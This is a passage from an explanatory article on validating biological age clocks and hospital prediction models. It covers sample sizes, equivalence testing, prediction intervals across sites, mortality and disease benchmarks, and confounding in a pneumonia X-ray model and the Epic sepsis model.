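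Suppose a clock's errors have a standard deviation of 4.2 years. R² is 0.50 in a cohort of older people whose ages have a standard deviation of 6 years, and 0.92 in a cohort of adults of all ages, with a standard deviation of 15 years.

| Measure | 95% interval wanted | People needed, older cohort | People needed, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | ±0.05 | 769 | 37 |
| Average error | ±0.5 years | 277 | 277 |
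| Calibration slope | ±0.1 | 386 | 35 |
| SD of errors | Within 10% | 235 | 235 |
| Minimum for the study | | 769 | 277 |

The average error is equally hard to estimate in both cohorts, but R² and the slope need many more people when ages are close together. Archer and colleagues suggest starting from the R² in the development study and then trying values 0.1 higher and lower. For a clock, this can badly underestimate the sample size if the new cohort has a narrower range of ages. The older cohort needs 769 people, but a team that used the figures for all adults (an R² of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 15) would recruit 277, or 623 if it also tried an R² of 0.82.

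Many published validations include far fewer people than this. Riley and colleagues cite a model that predicts pain from brain scans, which its builders tested on 53 people. Its R² was 0.40, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.60, and a sufficiently precise replacement study would need 886 people. The sample-size requirement also applies separately to each subgroup for which the team wants a precise estimate.

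### A p-value of 0.1 in 121 Austrians

One of the newest clocks shows how a small test can lead to an overconfident conclusion. *Mapping metabolic aging and disease-associated acceleration using an interpretable NMR-based clock* (Ibañez de Opakua, Bizkarguenaga and colleagues, 2026) estimates age from blood serum using nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which records radio signals from molecules in a strong magnetic field. The team derived 75 variables from these signals, including amino acid levels and estimates of routine blood tests such as albumin. The team selected 8,640 people from a pool of 29,390, aged 7 to 106, in six Spanish and Portuguese studies, so that all ages were well represented. On a random split, the clock had a correlation of 0.88 with calendar age and an RMSE of 8.7 years.

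The external test used 121 people aged 18 to 89 from Graz, Austria. This cohort was a good choice because the people, the country and the laboratory that measured the samples were all new. The correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.89 in a group of similar ages from the original data. The team then measured how far each person's clock age lay from the original regression line and compared the two groups with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The p-value was 0.1, which the paper describes as "statistically confirming that the model's behavior does not differ between populations".

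A p-value of 0.1 means that if the two distributions were identical, a gap at least as large as the one observed would turn up in one comparison out of ten. This is weak evidence of a difference, but it isn't evidence that the distributions are the same. A smaller cohort would have made a high p-value more likely even if the distributions differed, so treating a high p-value as reassurance favours the studies that provide the least information.

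A simpler test, of the average alone, shows the problem. Suppose the Austrians average 1.2 years above the line, with a standard deviation of 8 years, which is plausible for this clock. With 121 people, the standard error is 0.73 years and the p-value is 0.10. But because 1.2 is as far from 2.4 as it is from 0, the data fit a true offset of 2.4 years just as well as they fit no offset.

The published correlations suggest that the clock did behave differently in the two groups. A rough test of the difference between 0.81 in the Austrians and 0.89 in the comparison group gives a p-value of about 0.02 if the comparison group had only 121 people, and a smaller one if it had more. If both groups had the same spread of ages, the Austrians' clock ages were scattered about a third more widely around their own regression line. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is not very sensitive to such a difference.

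Ibañez de Opakua and colleagues report slopes of 0.66 in Austria and 0.69 in the comparison group, but they regressed clock age on calendar age. The calibration slope that Archer and colleagues use comes from the reverse regression. Dividing the squared correlation by the reported slope gives this calibration slope, which is 0.99 in Austria and 1.15 in the comparison group. Both are nearer the ideal value of 1 than the reported slopes. The Austrian slope is close to 1, although with 121 people its interval runs from about 0.87 to 1.12. By Archer's formulas, a cohort with this correlation would need about 480 people.

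A more worrying result in the same paper came from leaving out each of the six original studies in turn. The correlation averaged 0.49 and the RMSE averaged 14.2 years (range 9.0 to 20.4). The team suggests that leaving out a study removed people of particular ages and sexes from the training data, and warns that correlations are hard to interpret in narrow age ranges. A narrow range lowers the correlation but doesn't by itself raise the RMSE, so the missing training ages or other differences between the studies must account for the larger errors. The clock's published accuracy implies that ages in the balanced sample had a standard deviation of about 18 years. Unless ages in the worst study varied even more, predicting that study's average age for everyone would have produced a smaller RMSE than the clock did.

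Austria may have been an easy cohort, or the leave-one-out rounds may have been unfairly hard, and one external cohort of 121 people isn't enough to tell which. The answer affects the paper's main findings. All 11 patient groups had higher clock ages than the reference population, and 59 people who later had a heart attack or another cardiovascular event were already about 8 years above it. These groups also came from separate studies, so if the way a clinic collects blood can shift the clock ages of a healthy cohort by several years, some of the 8 years may have nothing to do with disease. The team acknowledges it can't exclude this confounding. Healthy controls recruited at the same clinics as the patients would have given a cleaner comparison.

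### Testing for sameness

To show that a clock behaves the same in a new cohort, a team has to use equivalence testing, which means choosing the smallest difference that would matter and showing that the true difference is smaller. If that margin is two years, the team tests two hypotheses, that the true difference is +2 years or more and that it is −2 years or less, each at the 5 per cent level. If it rejects both, the team can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −2 and +2 years.

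The examples below again assume a standard deviation of 8 years.

| Observed offset (years) | People | p for a difference | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 121 | 0.10 | 0.0 to 2.4 | Undecided |
| 0.3 | 121 | 0.68 | −0.9 to 1.5 | Equivalent |
| 1.2 | 1,210 | < 0.001 | 0.8 to 1.6 | A real offset, but equivalent |
| 3.0 | 1,210 | < 0.001 | 2.6 to 3.4 | Not equivalent |

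The same offset of 1.2 years is not statistically significant in the small cohort, but the data there are too few to settle whether it is acceptable. In the large cohort it is highly significant, yet small enough to accept. The ordinary p-value is therefore a misleading guide to whether the clock is safe to use, because it favours the small cohort's result when only the large cohort shows that the offset is acceptable.

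The margin has to be based on the intended use. In the NMR study, patients with inflammatory bowel disease who were in remission had clock ages about three years lower, relative to the line, than patients with active disease. Detecting effects of that size across sites would require a margin well below three years. To have an 80 per cent chance of establishing equivalence within two years, a study needs about 138 people if the true offset is zero and about 396 if it is one year. Besides the average offset, the calibration slope and the scatter need their own margins, and the Austrian cohort might well have failed on scatter.

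### What to expect at the next site

A precise result in one new cohort does not show how a model will perform in the next. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of a model for deaths in hospital from covid-19 in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. On average, the number of deaths was 0.65 times the number predicted. But the 95 per cent prediction interval for a new cohort ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so the next hospital to use the model might see fewer than a quarter of the predicted deaths or nearly twice as many.

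A prediction interval is wider than a confidence interval because it includes the variation between sites. If a team tests a clock in k large cohorts, and the average errors have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s across cohorts, the prediction interval is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where t is the usual critical value with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The confidence interval for the mean is m ± t × s / √k. With s at 3 years, the two behave very differently as the number of cohorts grows.

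| Cohorts | Confidence interval for the mean error (years) | Prediction interval for the next cohort (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±7.5 | ±14.9 |
| 5 | ±3.7 | ±9.1 |
| 10 | ±2.1 | ±7.1 |
| 30 | ±1.1 | ±6.2 |

With more cohorts, the width of the confidence interval shrinks towards zero, but the prediction interval never falls below 5.9 years either way. A clock can therefore be right on average across the world and still be six years out in a particular laboratory. Adding people to the existing cohorts doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the number of cohorts and the differences between them. With only three cohorts, the prediction interval is so wide that it gives almost no information about the clock's error in a fourth.

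When the cohorts are small, s also includes sampling error, which a random-effects meta-analysis can separate from real differences between cohorts. The calculation also assumes that the next site resembles a random draw from the same kinds of site, so a prediction interval based on ten university hospitals in northern Europe doesn't apply to a clinic in Lima.

### Can a clock ever be "validated"?

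Van Calster and colleagues argue that a prediction model should never be called validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. Their clearest example of change over time is EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying after heart surgery. In over 317,000 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1 to 2.8 per cent, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6 to 7.6 per cent. The overestimate therefore grew from a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, yet the model still ranked patients by risk about as well as before. A team that monitored only the ranking would have missed the growing overestimate, just as a team that monitors only a clock's correlation will miss an offset from a new chip.

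They also criticise researchers who call a model validated if the confidence interval in the new data includes the originally reported value. Small studies pass this test more easily because their intervals are wider. By this standard, the 21 Cuban controls would validate any clock with a reported correlation between 0.35 and 0.86. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* adds that the term "validated" is ill defined and that people may wrongly take it to mean a model is approved for clinical use.

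Van Calster and colleagues question whether journals should require an external validation in every paper on a new model, since builders may then pick the one cohort in which the model did well. They would prefer fewer new models and more thorough tests of the promising ones. They accept that recent good results in tens of varied locations would be reassuring, but would not guarantee that the model works in the next one.

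No empirical result comes with a guarantee, and even a drug trial doesn't prove that the drug will work next year. But a clock is more exposed to change than most drugs, because a tablet has the same ingredients wherever a patient takes it, while a clock's inputs depend on a laboratory that its builders don't control. This is best taken as a reason to word claims carefully, since "validated" suggests that the clock has a permanent property, when the evidence concerns one version, in certain people, on a certain instrument, during certain years.

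A regulator has to approve or refuse a product without waiting for certainty, but it can approve a limited claim that a buyer can check, even if that is less impressive than "clinically validated". For example, the claim might cover version 2 of a clock, used on blood from adults aged 40 to 80 and measured on one named chip, with an average error at a new laboratory of between −3 and +4 years. If the company changed the chip, the software or the sample type, the claim would lapse until the company had remeasured stored samples and shown equivalence within a stated margin.

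Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local study before anyone uses a model in a new place, followed by monitoring. The local study is slow for a model that predicts death, because the hospital has to wait for the outcomes, but quick for a clock that predicts calendar age, because everyone's age is already known. If the clock's errors have a standard deviation of 4.2 years, about 70 local people are enough to estimate the average error to within one year. The NMR clock's errors have a standard deviation of 8.7 years, so it needs about 290. However, the local study can only test how accurately a clock predicts calendar age, not whether the age gap is related to health.

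### Reporting standards, and how far clocks fall short

Two standards now cover much of external validation for medical prediction models. One of them, TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report, whether the model is a simple regression or a neural network. The items include where the data came from, how the team prepared them, how it chose the sample size, how the test data differ from the training data, and how performance varies between subgroups and sites. The list also includes the protocol, the code and enough detail for other people to run the model.

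PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging studies rather than reporting them. Reviewers answer 16 questions about a model's development and 18 about its testing, grouped under participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. They then rate the quality of the development, the risk of bias in the test, and how well the study applies to their intended use. A high risk of bias means that the published accuracy may be wrong, but it doesn't show that the model is bad. Similarly, reporting every item on the TRIPOD+AI checklist doesn't show that a clock is useful.

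Whether a model counts as externally validated also depends on how strictly the term is defined. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* reviews seven models that predict the outcomes of peritonitis, an infection of the abdominal lining, in dialysis patients. One of the seven had been externally validated under a strict definition, and three under a looser one. No study fully reported both the calibration slope and the intercept.

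Clocks based on ordinary blood tests have a similar record. *AI Blood Clocks Lack Basic Clinical Validation* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a systematic review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that covers 30 studies and nearly 3.8 million participant records. According to the summary, 19 of the 30 studies had a high risk of bias, mostly because of the analysis, and 90 per cent ignored calibration and fairness between groups. Of the 25 studies that predicted calendar age, 80 per cent did not correct for regression to the mean.

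Yesil reports a median MAE of 6.5 years for the calendar-age clocks, with a range from 3.0 to 11.4. Judging whether that is good requires a baseline. In the UK Biobank, where ages have a standard deviation of about 8.2 years, guessing the average age for everyone would give an MAE of about 6.5 to 7 years. A clock with the median error would be nearly useless for predicting age there, but the same error would be reasonably good in a cohort aged 20 to 90. The age gaps still carried some information about health, because in all 14 studies that examined mortality, people with larger gaps were more likely to die, with the risk rising by 2 to 9 per cent for each extra year.

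## How can a clock be validated when biological age cannot be observed?

Anyone who knows a person's date of birth can check a clock's estimate of calendar age. Biological age has no such record. Kriukov, Efimov and colleagues (2025), in *ComputAgeBench*, define it as a person's general health expressed in years, so a 30-year-old who is only as healthy as the average 40-year-old has a biological age of 40. They write

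B = C + Δ

where B is biological age, C is calendar age and Δ is the difference that researchers hope the age gap measures. No instrument measures B or Δ, so researchers have to test a clock against something they expect biological age to affect, such as survival, disease or the response to treatment. *Validation of biomarkers of aging* (2024) notes that the field has no consensus on how to validate such markers before clinical use.

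### A perfect age predictor has no age gap

The builders of a calendar-age clock try to minimise its errors, but its users treat those errors as information about ageing. A clock that predicted calendar age perfectly would give everyone an age gap of zero, including a person about to die of heart failure. Kriukov and colleagues call this the biomarkers paradox. Any use of the age gap assumes that the clock's errors contain information about ageing, an assumption that Sluiskes, Goeman and colleagues (2024) examine in *Clarifying the biological and statistical assumptions of cross-sectional biological age predictors*.

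A less accurate clock isn't necessarily better. Suppose Δ has an SD of 4 years across people, and two clocks follow biological age while a third follows calendar age.

| Clock | What it follows | SD of its noise (years) | RMSE against calendar age (years) | Correlation of age gap with Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Biological age | 6 | 7.2 | 0.55 |
| E | Biological age | 3 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| F | Calendar age | 2 | 2.0 | 0 |

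Clock E is better than Clock D on both measures because it has less noise. Clock F is the most accurate of the three, but its age gap is entirely noise. Improving a clock's accuracy can therefore make its age gap more or less informative, depending on whether the builders removed noise or chose sites that change with time regardless of health.

Zhang, Vallerga and colleagues (2019), in *Improved precision of epigenetic clock estimates across tissues*, estimated how much of the variation in age all the methylation sites on a chip could explain together. They found 99 to 100 per cent in two cohorts, and about zero when they shuffled the ages, so a nearly perfect predictor of age should be possible with enough training data. They then trained clocks on 65 combinations of 14 cohorts. Accuracy improved as the training sets grew, and the best clock had an RMSE of 2.0 years.

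The team tested the link with mortality in two Scottish cohorts, one born in 1921 and the other in 1936, and left the cohort being tested out of the training data. The results are hazard ratios, where a ratio of 1.2 per five years means that people whose age gap is five years larger die at 1.2 times the rate, other things being equal.

| Clock | SD of clock age, 1921 and 1936 cohorts | Hazard ratio per 5 years, 1921 cohort | Hazard ratio per 5 years, 1936 cohort |
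|---|---|---|---|
| Hannum | 6.2 and 5.7 | 1.12 (1.02–1.23) | 1.18 (1.02–1.37) |
| Horvath | 6.9 and 6.4 | 1.09 (1.00–1.20) | 1.19 (1.06–1.32) |
| New clock, elastic net | 3.6 and 3.2 | 1.08 (0.91–1.27) | 1.00 (0.79–1.28) |
| New clock, BLUP | 3.3 and 2.8 | 1.20 (0.99–1.46) | 1.25 (0.95–1.64) |

(95 per cent intervals in brackets. BLUP, or best linear unbiased prediction, gives every site a small weight. Both new clocks are the versions with the most training data.)

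Zhang and colleagues conclude that the association with death weakens as age prediction improves. The elastic-net results fit this, but the BLUP clock's hazard ratios were higher than those of the older clocks, although not statistically significant. They were higher partly because they are given per five years of clock age, which is an unusually large gap on the new clocks. Per SD of clock age, the BLUP clock's hazard ratio is about 1.13 in both cohorts, compared with 1.13 and 1.25 for Horvath's clock. The confidence intervals also overlap widely. Better evidence for the conclusion is that the statistical association with mortality declined for both methods as the training set grew.

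Besides greater accuracy, a change in confounding by white blood cell mixture may have contributed to that decline. The older clocks' age gaps were related to this mixture, which is itself related to mortality. After the team adjusted for measured cell counts, the hazard ratio for Horvath's clock in the 1936 cohort fell from 1.19 to 1.14, and this was the only association in the table that remained significant. Larger training sets made the clocks less sensitive to cell mixture, so the new clocks' age gaps may have lost this source of confounding as well as any information about ageing.

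*A unified framework for systematic curation and evaluation of aging biomarkers* (Ying, Paulson and colleagues, 2025) compared published clocks. Their accuracy in predicting calendar age had a correlation of only 0.12 with their ability to predict mortality (P = 0.67). These figures imply a sample of about 15 clocks, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of roughly −0.4 to 0.6. The data are too few to show that accuracy and mortality prediction are unrelated, but they do not support using one as a substitute for the other.

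### Predicting death and disease

Follow-up studies test a clock on the assumption that biologically older people die or fall ill sooner. A clock that predicts neither death nor illness is hard to defend as a measure of biological age, but one that does predict them may be measuring something else, such as past smoking in the case of GrimAge.

Robinson and colleagues followed their 17,473 European participants for up to 28 years to test whether the five protein clocks predicted death and disease. The study combined a random sample of 4,115 people with others who had died or developed particular diseases, and used weights to correct for the extra cases. After adjustment for smoking, alcohol, weight, diet, exercise and education, the clocks' hazard ratios for death ranged from 1.27 to 1.37 per standard deviation of age gap. The average of the five clocks had a higher hazard ratio, 1.42.

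The correlations between the five age gaps were only 0.35 to 0.63. At 0.35, only about a quarter of the people in the top tenth on one clock would also be in the top tenth on the other, so a customer could get opposite results from two clocks that predict death about equally well. The gain from averaging suggests that the clocks share most of their information about mortality. If five equally variable gaps had correlations of 0.5 and only their shared part predicted death, averaging them would raise the logarithm of the hazard ratio by about 29 per cent, close to the actual rise of about a quarter. The shared part could be ageing, but it could also be inflammation or early disease.

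Robinson and colleagues tested whether early disease explained the associations by excluding events in the first five years, and most associations hardly changed. Across 22 diseases, they also found a correlation of 0.49 (P = 0.02) between the age gap's association with a disease and how steeply that disease becomes more common with age. This is some evidence that the clocks capture more than general ill health. The averaged gap predicted coronary heart disease (hazard ratio 1.31), stroke (1.37) and dementia (1.15), but not Parkinson's disease or breast cancer.

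The clocks also predicted mortality in Whitehall II, a study of British civil servants in which 1,643 of 6,240 participants died. Hazard ratios ranged from 1.17 for the weakest single clock to 1.32 for the average of all five. On the logarithmic scale, the association for the five-clock average was about a fifth weaker than in the first cohort. The two studies had collected plasma in tubes with different anticoagulants, so the clocks predicted health despite differences in both sample handling and cohort. However, the main European sample was overwhelmingly white, and the result may not apply to people of other ancestries.

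Associations with individual risk factors transferred less well. Heavier people had larger age gaps on the Wang clock and smaller ones on the Sathyan clock. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Wang's group trained on people aged 46 to 70 and Sathyan's on older people. People tend to gain weight in middle age but lose it late in life, so higher weight can raise the predicted age on the Wang clock and lower it on the Sathyan clock.

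Adding the clocks to questionnaire data only slightly improves predictions of who will die. The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs of people in which the one with the higher predicted risk dies first. It was 0.71 for age and sex alone. Adding either lifestyle factors or the averaged age gap raised it to 0.73, and adding both raised it to 0.74.

The largest comparison of methylation clocks comes from Edinburgh. *An unbiased comparison of 14 epigenetic clocks* (Mavrommatis, Belsky and colleagues, 2025) tested each clock against 174 diseases in 18,859 Scottish volunteers followed for ten years.

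| Clock | Training target | Diseases predicted, adjusted for age and sex | Diseases predicted, also adjusted for lifestyle and deprivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath | Calendar age | 17 | 1 |
| Hannum | Calendar age | 29 | 1 |
| PhenoAge | Phenotypic age | 54 | 22 |
| DunedinPACE | Pace of ageing | 72 | 33 |
| GrimAge2 | Mortality | 72 | 37 |

(Associations that remain significant after correction for 174 tests.)

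Across all 14 clocks, 176 associations remained after full adjustment, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Only nine involved clocks trained on calendar age. DunedinPACE was developed in a New Zealand cohort, so its ability to predict disease evidently carried over to Scotland. But all 18,859 samples came from one cohort and were measured on one type of chip, and the team calls for replication in diverse cohorts.

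The gains in prediction were again small. Adding GrimAge2 to ordinary risk factors raised the AUC for death within ten years from 0.851 to 0.865. Adding the clock raised the AUC for the disease by more than 0.01, with nominal significance, in only 32 of the 176 associations. *Traditional Disease Risk Factors Outperform Epigenetic Clocks* reports that ordinary risk factors predicted new disease better than the clocks did in a smaller cohort of middle-aged people followed for seven to nine years.

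The best-performing measure may also depend on the cohort. *Comparing fourteen consensus biomarkers of aging* ranks DunedinPACE as the strongest predictor of mortality in a Berlin cohort, but warns that other markers might perform better in a sample of different age or health.

Pyrgioti, Mesa Eguiagaray and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Ageing Biomarkers and Plasma Proteomic Signatures Associated With All‐Cause Mortality*, applied 11 published organ clocks based on blood proteins, all trained in the United States, to 861 members of the Scottish 1936 cohort, of whom 444 died over 16 years. The liver, immune and heart clocks had hazard ratios of 1.43, 1.42 and 1.38 per SD. GrimAge2, brain volume, lung function and cognitive ability had somewhat higher ratios in the same people, from 1.44 to 1.62. Zhang's most accurate elastic-net clock, which predicts calendar age, had a hazard ratio of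 1.00 in this cohort. GrimAge2 also uses blood methylation, so the methylation did contain information about mortality that Zhang's clock left out.

### Telling patients from healthy people

Follow-up takes years, and the mortality records that go with methylation data are rarely public. Kriukov and colleagues therefore built ComputAgeBench, a benchmark that needs neither. It contains 10,410 samples from 66 public datasets, all but one from blood, and covers 19 conditions that the team judged to accelerate ageing. Each condition had to be chronic, shorten life even with treatment, and affect the whole body, so that its effects might appear in blood.

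The benchmark has four parts:

- In datasets with both patients and healthy controls, it counts how often the patients' average age gap is significantly larger.
- In datasets with patients only, it counts how often their average age gap is significantly above zero.
- It measures the median absolute error in healthy people.
- It measures the median signed error in healthy people, which shows whether the clock tends to give ages that are too high.

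The overall score is

score = S₂ + S₁ × [1 − max(0, bias) / error]

where S₂ is the count with controls, S₁ the count without them, bias the median signed error and error the median absolute error. The bracket reduces the credit for patient-only datasets if a clock also makes healthy people look old. GrimAge2, for example, scores 14 + 20 × (1 − 9.3/9.8), or about 15.

| Rank of 13 | Clock | With controls | Patients only | Median error (years) | Bias (years) | Score |
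|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PhenoAge, updated version | 20 | 9 | 7.6 | −2.6 | 29.0 |
| 2 | GrimAge | 14 | 15 | 7.5 | +5.7 | 17.4 |
| 3 | PhenoAge | 9 | 7 | 8.0 | −4.2 | 16.0 |
| 4 | GrimAge2 | 14 | 20 | 9.8 | +9.3 | 15.1 |
| 5 | Horvath | 3 | 12 | 5.4 | −0.1 | 15.0 |
| 6 | Skin and Blood | 5 | 12 | 4.1 | +1.1 | 13.9 |
| 12= | Zhang (elastic net) | 2 | 19 | 10.5 | +9.6 | 3.7 |
| 12= | Hannum | 1 | 17 | 7.5 | +6.3 | 3.7 |

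The overall score can mislead. GrimAge2 and Horvath's clock have almost the same score, but GrimAge2 detected a difference in 14 datasets with controls and Horvath's clock in only three. Most of the Horvath score comes from patients with no controls. The penalty for bias doesn't make those results reliable, because it uses the average bias over all datasets, which can hide a large offset in one laboratory. The number of datasets with controls in which a clock detects a difference is the better guide, because such an offset cancels if it affects patients and controls equally.

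Even the age accuracy of Zhang's clock did not transfer to the benchmark. Its best RMSE in the original tests was 2.0 years, but its median error in the benchmark was 10.5 years, nearly all in one direction. The benchmark used processed data from dozens of studies and filled in missing sites with standard values, so differences in processing may explain the larger error.

No clock detected faster ageing in cardiovascular or metabolic disease after correction for multiple tests. Most successes were in immune conditions, chiefly HIV infection, which directly affects the cells in a blood sample. A clock could pass that test just by detecting a change in immune cells. It could also be a good clock and still fail, if heart disease doesn't age the blood or the dataset is too small. The benchmark accepts datasets with as few as ten samples. Even with 20 patients and 20 controls, the true difference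 would have to be about four years for a single test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, assuming the age gaps have an SD of 5 years.

The number of significant results across datasets therefore depends on both the size of the effect and the size of each study. Estimating the difference in years in each dataset, and how much it varies between datasets on the same disease, would show more directly whether a result transfers. A result may not transfer. For example, Horvath's clock separated Alzheimer's patients from controls in the White MAGENTA cohort but in none of the admixed ones.

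### Responding to treatment

If a treatment slows ageing, a valid clock should detect the change. But no treatment has been shown to slow ageing in people, so when a clock shows no change in a trial, the treatment may not have worked or the clock may have missed its effect.

In *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*, Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026) assembled 51 studies, each with blood samples from before and after a proposed longevity treatment. The database, TranslAGE, holds 3,128 samples, and the team ran the same 16 clocks on each study. Some of the data and several of the authors came from the testing company TruDiagnostic.

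The treatments lowered clock readings by an average of 0.06 SD, or roughly four months by the team's own conversion of 0.2 SD to about one year. Clocks trained on mortality or pace of ageing responded most consistently. DunedinPACE fell significantly in 16 studies and rose in one, while the original calendar-age clocks moved in either direction with no clear pattern.

The team reports that 19 treatments significantly lowered clock age across the 16 clocks, but that number is probably too high. The test treats the clocks as 16 independent observations, although they all use the same people's blood. If chance changes in the clocks correlate with one another at 0.4, the true uncertainty is more than three times what the test assumes. A batch effect between the first and second blood draws could also shift many clocks together. The test compares each person's samples before and after treatment,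 without subtracting the change in an untreated group.

Repeated studies of the same treatment are therefore better evidence than agreement between clocks. Drugs that block TNF, an inflammatory protein, lowered the age estimates of nearly all the newer clocks in patients with arthritis and in patients with inflammatory bowel disease. Two trials of Mediterranean diets in healthy people also agreed with each other. The five studies of senolytics, drugs meant to clear worn-out cells, disagreed, and one clock's estimates moved in opposite directions in different studies.

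Responses also depended on the participants' health. A principal-component version of PhenoAge fell by 0.32 SD on average in ten studies of people with a disease, but by about 0.04 SD in 41 studies of healthy people. A trial in patients is therefore a poor guide to how much the same clock will change in healthy volunteers. DunedinPACE's response did not differ significantly between the two groups.

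The result for TNF blockers is consistent across studies, but it may reflect reduced inflammation rather than slower ageing. GrimAge2 includes a methylation-based estimate of C-reactive protein, a standard marker of inflammation, so an effective arthritis drug could lower the clock's estimate without slowing ageing. Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also note that nobody has established how large a change in a clock would matter to a patient. To justify using a clock in place of survival in a trial, researchers would need to show that treatments that lower its estimate also reduce later disease or death.

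### Age accuracy and health prediction need separate tests

A clock can keep one of these abilities in a new cohort and lose the other. The Tanaka and Lehallier protein clocks underestimated age in the European samples, yet their adjusted age gaps still predicted death. Some cohorts are suitable for testing only one ability. In the Scottish study of organ clocks, everyone was about 72 or 73, so the data could show whether an age gap predicted death but could show almost nothing about whether the clocks could distinguish a 50-year-old from an 80-year-old.

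The two tests also differ greatly in how many people and how much time they need. A local age test needs only about 70 people for a typical clock. Estimating a hazard ratio of 1.30 per SD with an interval from 1.18 to 1.44 takes about 384 deaths, because the standard error of the log hazard ratio is roughly 1/√D, where D is the number of deaths. In the random sample that Robinson and colleagues used, 9.6 per cent of people died during an average of 17 years, so a new study of similar people would have to follow about 4,000 of them for as long.

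Stored blood can shorten the wait for deaths to accumulate. Whitehall II collected its samples in the late 1990s, and the deaths were already on record when researchers calculated the protein clocks. A company that wants to sell a mortality-related clock in a new country could look for a similar collection there, with samples that suit its platform. If none exists, the company can still check for an offset by comparing the clock's predictions with local people's actual ages, but it has no local evidence that a customer with a larger age gap is more likely to die.

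## Do predictors used in hospitals fail in the same way?

Hospital models fail for many of the same reasons as age clocks, such as when the instrument changes or when a sample's source reveals its label in the training data. They can also fail because a diagnosis, unlike calendar age, depends partly on who records it and on what doctors do after they see the prediction.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

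Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The AUC in the table is the chance that a model scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it.

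| Trained on | New images from the training source | NIH only | Mount Sinai only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The models trained at one hospital lost accuracy at the other. Their smaller losses in Indiana were not statistically significant, but only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real loss.

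At each hospital, the model trained on both did about as well as a model trained on that hospital alone. It seemed much better than the other two only on the joint test, where its score of 0.931 came from comparing images across hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones, so about 92 per cent of the pneumonia cases in the joint test came from Mount Sinai and about 80 per cent of the other images from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using no information about the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.86.

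A network can do this only if it can recognise the hospital, and Zech and colleagues trained one to identify where an image came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95 per cent certainty.

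To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the inflated scores, the team built five training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall prevalence of 5 per cent.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
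| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The five models ranked in exactly the opposite order in Indiana from their order on the internal test. The intervals for the Indiana scores are wide and overlap, so the order could partly be due to chance. However, the gap between internal and external accuracy was significant for all four unbalanced sets and absent for the balanced one.

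This is the same error that the laboratory-only age model made, but in a real dataset. The prevalence of pneumonia differed between the training hospitals, so each hospital's marks helped predict who had it. Testing at a third hospital, in Indiana, exposed a concept shift, because the marks there no longer indicated who had pneumonia. A change in prevalence alone cannot explain the drop in AUC between NIH and Mount Sinai, because AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of patients who are ill. The patients, the equipment or the definition of pneumonia must also have differed.

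Developing a model for one hospital doesn't remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly distinguished inpatient images from emergency ones in all 6,254 cases. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41 versus 33 per cent). The researchers noticed the difference in equipment only when they later looked through the images.

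### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record software to many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. It was a penalised regression, like most methylation clocks. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18 per cent of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

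The change of hospital may not be the main reason for the difference. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so some of its correct predictions may have depended on a doctor already suspecting an infection. The Michigan test therefore changed the target as well as the patients, and the fall in AUC doesn't show how much each change contributed.

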